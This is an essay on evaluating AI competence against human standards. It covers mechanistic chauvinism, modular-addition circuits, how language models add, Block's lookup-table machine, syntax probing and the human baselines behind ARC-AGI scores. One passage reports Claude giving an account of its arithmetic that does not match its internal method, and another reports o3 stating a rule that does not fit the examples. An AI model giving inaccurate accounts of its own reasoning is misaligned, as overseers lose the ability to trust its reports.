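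In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for people in typed conversation. He recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet fail the test because what it did was very different from what a person does. He thought this a strong objection, but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did pass. Mechanistic chauvinists reject even machines that pass, if they work differently from people.

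### When a difference in method is evidence

In Millière and Rathkopf's definition, the chauvinist assumes that any substantive difference in strategy "counts as evidence" that the model's solution lacks generality, and concludes that the model isn't competent, however well it performs. The assumption is often reasonable. People have used their own methods of adding numbers or understanding sentences in a huge variety of situations, so we know roughly where those methods work. An unfamiliar method might be a shortcut that works only on the test, like BERT's reliance on shared words.

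Suppose nine in ten models with a humanlike method can handle new material, but only five in ten with an unfamiliar method can. An evaluator who learns that a model's method is unfamiliar should be less confident that it can handle new material. But if the model then handles a wide range of new material, its unfamiliar method is little reason to doubt it. Treating the difference in method as decisive, whatever such tests show, is chauvinism.

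### Addition on a circle

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the error by imagining a model that learns a general algorithm for addition different from the one people use. Researchers have found something close to this in small networks that learn modular addition, or clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

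The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it has to combine these with trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between one number and the next. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is the correct answer:

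score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With w = 2π/7, or about 51.4°, the number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The score for c = 2 is therefore cos(0) = 1, and the scores for its neighbours, 1 and 3, are about 0.62.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, each with a different w. A circle of frequency k has w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus, so consecutive numbers are k steps apart. The table shows the effect for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

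| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The main network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours each score about −2.

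Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines reduced its error on unseen sums further.

The network adds two numbers by multiplying sines and cosines, which few people would do. This difference from human arithmetic is no reason to deny that the network can add modulo 113, because its method works for essentially every pair of numbers in the task, including the 70% it was not trained on. The ability is narrow, though. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind this method, "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". The network cannot take 114 as an input, whereas a child who learns column addition can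 apply it to numbers of any length.

### The clock and the pizza

Different networks may also use different methods for the same task. Nanda's team described one method, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the Clock. The paper also reports a second, the Pizza. A network using the Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two it has to add. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line that runs from 2 to 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

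The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network can't tell them apart, because every line passes through the centre. Pairs that are nearly opposite cause a milder version of the same problem. In the formula, the Clock's score is multiplied by an extra factor:

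score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the example with modulus 7, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer. The correct answer's lead over its neighbours therefore shrinks from 0.34 to 0.08.

Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. In a Pizza network with modulus 59, Zhong and colleagues found that a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%. Judging the network by one circle alone would therefore underrate it. Its flawed circuits compensate for one another's errors, which is the opposite of the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

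A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025), describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, the only positive number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency gives a rough group of candidates rather than an exact remainder, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap.

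In December 2025, an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, examined the models that Zhong's team had published as examples of the two methods (*On the geometry and topology of representations*). Just after the step where the methods should differ, the points in both models formed nearly the same flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it naturally. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circular arrangement as established and studies how training produces it.

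Two networks can look different to researchers who compare their formulas but the same to researchers who compare their overall plans. The same could be true of a person and a machine. A critic who rejects a model because it adds in a different way therefore has to specify the level at which it differs and explain why that difference would make its additions less reliable.

### How language models add

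Ordinary language models learn to add from general text, and researchers have looked inside several to see how they add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths, one to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. If the first path put the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, and the second gave a last digit of 5, the only possible answer would be 95.

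When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their judgments by common beliefs about what influences people.

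Claude's false explanation shows that an evaluator can't find out whether a model's method is humanlike by asking the model. It doesn't show that Claude can't add, any more than a shopper's false explanation shows that she can't choose stockings. Anthropic's evidence is also incomplete, since its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. A single worked sum doesn't show whether the two paths would still give the right answer with much larger numbers.

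Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together make a kind of helix. Position on the circle with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, while the circle with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even.

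In GPT-J, one set of components copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Later layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that the model uses these helices by replacing its activations with values calculated from the fitted helix. This restored the right answer nearly as well as the real activations did. Values from a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

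They think the models combine the helices with the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate this step. The finding that the Clock does not arise naturally in small networks is another reason for caution, although it may not apply to language models. The evidence that the models use circles is stronger than the evidence that they use the Clock.

The helix also has limits as a general method. All three models did worse on sums with larger numbers, and GPT-J seems to represent numbers of 100 or more differently. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix explained less of what the model was doing. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

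Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a less flattering description of similar models. They found that many individual neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. None of these rules gives the answer alone, but together they usually make the correct answer, here 158, the most probable token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they regard as neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorization.

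They could match 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching rules than those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not explain its mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less strongly. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

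The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to the circle with period 2 will look like a rule about even numbers, and one that responds to the line will look like a rule about size. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as part of a larger mechanism and acknowledge that they sorted the neurons into categories people had devised.

They also point out that the algorithms people use depend on splitting a number into digits, whereas the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads numbers this way can't apply column addition directly, so using another method is not a defect in itself. The serious criticism of the bag of heuristics is that it fails on sums a sound algorithm would get right, and this would be just as serious if people added the same way.

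### Lookup tables and Block's machine

A system doesn't have to work like a human to be competent, but how it gets its answers still matters. A lookup table of all 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used would get 100% on their test and beat all three language models, but it couldn't do any other sum. To cover every pair of numbers with up to six digits, it would need a trillion entries. In a preprint of their article, Millière and Rathkopf say that a model relying on such a table would not be competent at addition, because it could not apply what it had memorized to new cases. They link competence to the generality and flexibility of a system's computations.

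The published article leaves out the lookup table, though it still says that a robust, generalizable strategy is what matters. Its definition of competence, the computational capacity to meet a standard under fair conditions, doesn't include this requirement. If the standard covers a fixed set of problems, a complete table meets it. Nanda's task has only 12,769 problems, so a complete table would give the same answers as a perfect network, with no new cases to tell them apart. But when given only 30% of the sums, the network worked out nearly all the rest, whereas a table with 30% of the entries can answer only those.

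In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block used an enormous lookup table to argue that good behaviour is never enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation of a limited length. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and gives the next reply from it. It could pass Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

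Block held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, which leaves room for beings that process information very differently from us. His lookup-table machine fails because it works nothing out, not because it is unlike a person. It would be no more intelligent if human brains turned out to contain a few lookup tables, as they perhaps do for facts like 7 × 8 = 56.

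Nobody could build Block's machine. If the tester could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block accepted this, since he was arguing about what intelligence is, not which machines could exist. But the size of the list matters for evaluators, because it shows that a model of ordinary size that handles a great variety of new problems can't have stored every answer. Its success is therefore indirect evidence about its mechanism. This evidence is weaker when the problems resemble the training data, because a much smaller store of answers might be enough.

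### The dispute over syntax

Millière and Rathkopf's main real-world example of mechanistic chauvinism comes from linguistics. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, explain language by rules that build sentences out of nested phrases. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and ask "Is the boy who is tall happy?" Moving the first "is" would give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who tall is happy?" The correct rule picks out the verb of the main clause, wherever it comes, so it depends on the sentence's structure and not only on word order.

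According to Millière and Rathkopf, many of these linguists would say that language models lack genuine syntactic competence because their success comes from statistical prediction rather than knowledge of such rules. Of the three works they cite for this view, two date from 1965 and 2015, before large language models existed. The third is *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull.

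Most of the essay's arguments are not chauvinist. One is that such programs may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. This is a testable prediction about performance. Another is the familiar objection that children acquire a grammar from far less data than the programs need.

The essay's deepest argument is that these programs learn languages no human could acquire just as easily as they learn real ones, so they can't explain why human languages are as they are. Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, including some with shuffled words and some with a rule that required counting words. The models learned ordinary English more easily. This is evidence against the strongest version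 of the claim, but the languages that are hard for a model may not be the ones a child can't learn.

Millière and Rathkopf reply to the linguists that growing evidence shows language models representing hierarchical structure internally, citing a survey chapter by Millière. One of the best-known experiments is in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), in which Hewitt and Manning studied BERT and an earlier model. Both models turn each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Hewitt and Manning found a way to project these points so that the distance between two words roughly matched the number of links between them in a linguist's tree diagram.

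A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so this result alone doesn't show that BERT relies on the structure. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in 2021 by altering BERT's representation of whether a word was inside a relative clause, such as "that the girl feeds". BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs changed in the direction English grammar predicts. This is good evidence that BERT uses some hierarchical information for agreement, though not that it has a complete grammar.

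Generative linguists can reply that a model might track structure well enough for the kinds of sentences it has seen often without having a rule that covers every sentence. Researchers can test this claim about generality on rare constructions. If models failed on those even with the auxiliary demands removed, the linguists would have a good argument that did not depend on human likeness.

Linguists can also reply that "competence" is a technical term for the knowledge of language in a human speaker's mind. A language model could then judge the grammaticality of every sentence correctly and still lack competence, because it would not have that human system. This definition is reasonable for linguists, since they study human language, but it gives them no reason to expect the model to make mistakes or to call its grasp of grammar shallow. Millière and Rathkopf's criticism is fair if someone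 moves from the technical sense of "competence" to the ordinary one without further evidence. It is unfair to linguists who only want to know whether a model explains how people acquire language, since a system can be very good at grammar and still be a poor model of how children learn it.

### Which levels of explanation matter

Millière and Rathkopf use a framework from David Marr's 1982 book *Vision* to decide which differences are relevant to competence. Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child who adds columns of digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be following the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register,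 even though a brain and a cash register are physically very different.

Millière and Rathkopf want debates about competence to stay at the computational and algorithmic levels. That restriction doesn't rule out the generative linguists' definition of syntactic competence, because a theory of grammar is not a theory about neurons. Marr regarded Chomsky's theory as belonging to the computational level. If a linguist defines syntactic competence by a specific set of rules, researchers can investigate whether a language model follows them, so the definition doesn't make the model "incompetent by fiat", in Millière and Rathkopf's phrase. A better objection is that the definition is too narrow for judging ability.

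They exclude the physical level because a definition requiring, for example, a biological substrate would settle an empirical question by definition. This is a good objection to someone who stipulates that only living things can think. But many people who believe that biology matters have arguments for it. John Searle, for instance, held that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Others might hypothesize that some mental capacities depend on having a body to keep alive, and look for evidence in animals.

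Excluding physical facts doesn't answer these views. Millière and Rathkopf write that their investigation "explicitly sets aside" such facts, which is a fair way to limit their topic. But anyone who then concluded that biology makes no difference would be begging the question.

Ignoring what a system is made of is a bigger assumption for some capacities than for others. It assumes little for addition, since a system can add if it reliably gets sums right, including new ones, and nobody thinks a calculator fails to add because it is made of silicon. Physical facts can still matter indirectly. Slow hardware may keep a self-driving car from braking in time, but the same limit applies to a human driver with slow reactions.

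Pain is different, because no task defines it. A machine could report pain and avoid damage, and people would still disagree about whether it felt anything, because they disagree about whether the right computation is enough for feeling. Understanding is a harder case, because some people use the word for an ability to explain and apply what one has learned, while others, like Searle, think it requires more than any performance can show. Millière and Rathkopf's approach works for the first sense, but adopting it doesn't refute Searle.

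## Which humans set the standard, and whether humans should

Evaluators can test whether a machine can add without knowing how well people add. For less clearly defined abilities, they often ask whether a machine has reached "human level", and the answer can depend on which humans they mean.

ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games, shows how large the difference can be. Each puzzle presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People averaged 60% when the benchmark came out, as Johnivan (2025) reported in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*. But at least two people had solved each puzzle, so ARC Prize's leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, far above the average test-taker but below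 the panel.

The panel's score combines the results of several people. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) gave each puzzle to between two and ten people and kept only those that at least two people solved. Pooling answers this way makes ordinary solvers look almost perfect. If nine people each had an even chance of solving each puzzle, 98% of the puzzles would be solved by at least two of them.

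Pooling answers raises machines' scores too. In a 2020 competition on the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the best program solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, while all the competing teams together solved 49%. Comparing a single model with a pooled human panel therefore gives the humans an advantage.

Other human scores vary just as much. The figures below come from the launch report, from Chollet and colleagues, from *H-ARC* (2024), which tested online workers, and from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

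| Benchmark | Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private puzzles | 97% and 98% | Two individual testers |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | 47.8% | Average person, one attempt |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | 64.2% | Average person, three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation puzzles | 98.8% | Puzzles that at least one person solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | Average given at the launch |
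| ARC-AGI-2, all candidate puzzles | 62% | Successful attempts, including at puzzles later dropped |
| ARC-AGI-2, after selection | 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 53% or less | The post's estimate |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

The post's estimate is the most relevant for comparing people with models, because the leaderboard scores models on the semi-private puzzles. The post's author used a chart to estimate that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of these puzzles, out of the nine or ten who usually tried. The author suspects that easier training puzzles raised the 75% figure, and couldn't find out which puzzles the 60% figure covered.

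The 100% figure also partly reflects selection. ARC Prize acknowledged that the process produced a collection of very difficult puzzles, which it set aside. Some hard puzzles probably stayed in by luck, because a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve still has about a 26% chance of being solved by at least two people in a group of nine.

The average may understate what people can do, though. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of a fixed payment of $115 to $150. According to the post, the best way to earn money was to skip hard puzzles quickly. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping one after that would have counted as a failure. Treating the 60% as the limit of what ordinary people can do would be auxiliary oversight applied to humans.

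### A standard closer to the typical player

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, again paying them a fixed amount plus $5 for each success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a game went back to its designers if fewer than two people completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* therefore describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, and 145 of them (42%) finished the last level.

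A model's score on these games depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline, but found that one lucky early choice could set the standard. It now uses the median player. In Buckner's notation, this is a move from ms++ towards ms+. But a model must complete every level to score 100%, and most people who played the public games did not complete them all.

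Better reporting would prevent some of this confusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took a test, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. They must also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. They have to justify summarizing human performance by anything other than the average or the measure they used for the model. Under this rule, people who run a leaderboard would have to explain why they compare a single model with a pooled panel.

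The standard applies only to chemistry and biology, but the ARC studies suggest that the same details matter elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues say earlier human scores are hard to compare because participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces differed. Researchers should therefore also report how they paid participants and whether participants had reason to persist with a hard question.

### When a demanding standard is fair

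ARC Prize writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is here when a system can learn like a human," a description that ordinary children meet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, used a much stricter definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person comes close, since an excellent tax lawyer is rarely also an excellent translator and programmer. The experts' median forecast of 2050, which assumes AGI arrives this century, applies to this stricter standard and is little evidence of when machines will first be able to reason.

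Whether a strict standard is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Buckner lists five purposes: metaphysical, semantic, practical, modelling, and engineering or medical. These seem to require different human standards, though he doesn't assign one to each.

A metaphysical inquiry looks for the different forms intelligence can take in nature or in machines. People are one example, and requiring other systems to match them would exclude the unfamiliar cases the inquiry is meant to find. A semantic project, such as clarifying what "reasoning" means, needs a standard that typical people meet, as Hume's Dictum requires. Otherwise the clarified word would no longer apply to most people.

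Buckner's practical purpose concerns the epistemic, ethical and legal status of other agents. For these decisions, the standard should come from the people who only just qualify for a given status. If people can sign contracts at 18, the law should require the understanding of an ordinary 18-year-old, not that of a lawyer. Moral status may not depend on a test, since newborn babies have it and cannot solve puzzles. If a baby deserves protection because it can suffer, a machine's puzzle scores don't show whether the machine deserves protection.

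For a scientific model of human thought, the standard is what people do, including their mistakes. Outperforming people therefore counts against the model, as when Centaur recalled 256 digits. Buckner concludes that such a model shouldn't be immune to adversarial examples, although it would still have to resist most of the images that fool networks but not people.

Engineering and medical projects include predicting how a treatment will affect the brain and replacing human labour. A network that predicts a treatment's effects has to resemble patients' brains in the respects that the treatment changes. A machine that replaces a worker has to do the job about as well as the worker would. A hospital can reasonably reject a program that reads X-rays less accurately than its radiologists. Most people would also fail this standard, even though they can see.

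The Forecasting Research Institute's definition suits questions about which jobs machines could take over, but using it to decide whether machines can think would be anthropofabulation.

Buckner says all five kinds of comparison should focus on the relevant underlying similarity between the two systems. This seems too strong when the comparison is about replacing human labour. An employer mainly needs the work done reliably, and similarity to people matters only if it helps predict when the machine will go wrong.

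### Whether human cognition has to be the yardstick

Even researchers who don't require human-level scores usually start from human abilities. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the natural yardstick for language models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking that relies on language and the models learned from text that people produced.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that researchers probably have to begin with people, but think it matters how researchers use the comparison. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind". On this view, researchers use a human ability as a guide to what to look for, without requiring every other example to match it.

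Buckner mentions a relevant case from animal research. Someone who assumed that a mental map of the surroundings has to come from sight would never look for one in bats or dolphins, which might build theirs by echolocation. The human case gives researchers a reason to look for a map, and if they find one built from echoes, they can drop the requirement of sight.

This is a good reply, because a single example can't show which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only one clock, which had a pendulum, wouldn't know whether clocks need pendulums. The reply therefore leaves the question open, but it gives no reason to think that language models have the ability.

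Learning from human text makes a model likely to write as people do, but not necessarily likely to process information as they do, which weakens the argument from training data. For example, when Claude added 36 and 59, it gave a humanlike explanation of a method that wasn't humanlike.

### How far the categories can change

Millière and Rathkopf expect the starting categories to change as researchers learn more about the mechanisms inside models. A better understanding of a mechanism may lead researchers to redefine an ability, and the new definition may then change which mechanisms they look for. Millière and Rathkopf think this could eventually produce a new set of categories, suited to the strengths and weaknesses of machines rather than people. They don't say how far researchers can revise the categories before they are studying something else.

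In the bat example, a researcher who asked whether bats have a map wanted to know whether they represent where things are. Dropping the requirement of sight doesn't change that question.

Memory is a harder case. A language model can copy text from its prompt word for word, but loses it when the conversation ends unless a program saves it. What it learned in training lasts, but it usually can't tell when or where it learned a particular fact. Neither kind of storage closely matches human short-term or long-term memory, so researchers might replace "memory" with two new categories. These would help a user who wants to know whether the model will still have her list of allergies next week, but not one who wants to know whether it can remember anything the way she remembers her wedding.

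Researchers who revise their categories can answer the original question only if the new categories still cover what the person asking wanted to know. Otherwise, they should say that they have replaced the question.

Defenders could also revise a category whenever a model fails to fit it, which would be no better than inventing a new excuse for each failure. A new category should help predict results that researchers haven't yet seen, which is close to what Buckner means by a definition's power. Researchers should also apply the category to people, in case it is only a flattering name for something everyone does badly.

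### How one test can flatter and underrate a machine

Judging machines by human standards can also make them look better than they are. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell argues that IQ tests, college admission tests and medical licensing exams rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines. A person who passes a medical exam probably understands a good deal of medicine, because few people could memorize enough answers to pass without understanding them. A model might instead have seen the questions in training, or put together an answer from similar ones.

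Anyone who assumes that passing a test means the same for a model as for a person shows anthropomorphic bias, and anyone who assumes this about failing risks anthropocentric bias. Both mistakes can come from believing that a test measures the same thing in models and people.

Mitchell's group found both kinds of error with simplified ARC puzzles, each about one basic concept, such as horizontal versus vertical. They asked people and three models (o3, Claude and Gemini) to produce the final grid and state the rule. The models received the grids as numbers standing for colours. When the models produced a correct grid, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

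The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as pictures. But they sometimes gave the intended rule and still got the grid wrong because of an unrelated visual error, such as misjudging its dimensions. In those cases, the score underrated their reasoning.

The two errors can offset each other in a total score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 grids right but finds the intended rule for only 42 of them. It also finds the intended rule for 15 puzzles whose grids it gets wrong. Its score of 60 is close to the 57 intended rules it found, but judging its reasoning by its grids would give the wrong result on 33 puzzles, the 18 it got right without the intended rule and the 15 it got wrong despite finding it.

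Stated rules are useful evidence only if they reflect how a model reached its answer. Mitchell reports that the models' rules almost always described the grids they produced, whether right or wrong. This makes the rules more credible, but a model could still have stated a rule it didn't use to produce the grid.

An unintended rule is not necessarily bad reasoning. Some of these rules fitted all the examples, but the model had missed the concept that the puzzle's designer had in mind. Rejecting them for that reason alone would be anthropocentric. A better objection is that some rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. Researchers could test this by renumbering the colours. If the model then produced a different pattern, its rule depended on the numbers rather than the picture.

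### Tests that start from the machine

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that the field relies too much on anthropomorphic thinking and recommend adding methods that don't start from human abilities. They would still keep comparisons with people. They credit anthropomorphic thinking with useful ideas such as chain-of-thought prompting, and allow that human cognition may be a proven template for intelligence.

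Ibrahim and Cheng analysed the abstracts of computer science papers to show how common this thinking is. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a word such as "model" or "system". Among papers about large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This is evidence about wording, not about how often researchers overrate models, since someone can write that a model "understands" a sentence and still test the model strictly.

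One alternative they discuss is the "teleological approach" of McCoy and colleagues, which starts from the problem a system was trained to solve. Language models learn to predict likely text, so they may do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task is otherwise the same. For instance, a model might reverse a list of words correctly when the result is a familiar sentence but fail when it is nonsense. An exam designed for people could easily miss this weakness, which McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4 and later in the reasoning model o1.

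An evaluator who found this pattern would still have to decide whether producing an unlikely answer was an auxiliary demand or whether the model had never learned to reverse lists in general. Testing people on the same lists would help, because they may also find nonsense harder to reverse. If they do, requiring equal accuracy on both kinds of list would set a standard that ordinary people don't meet.
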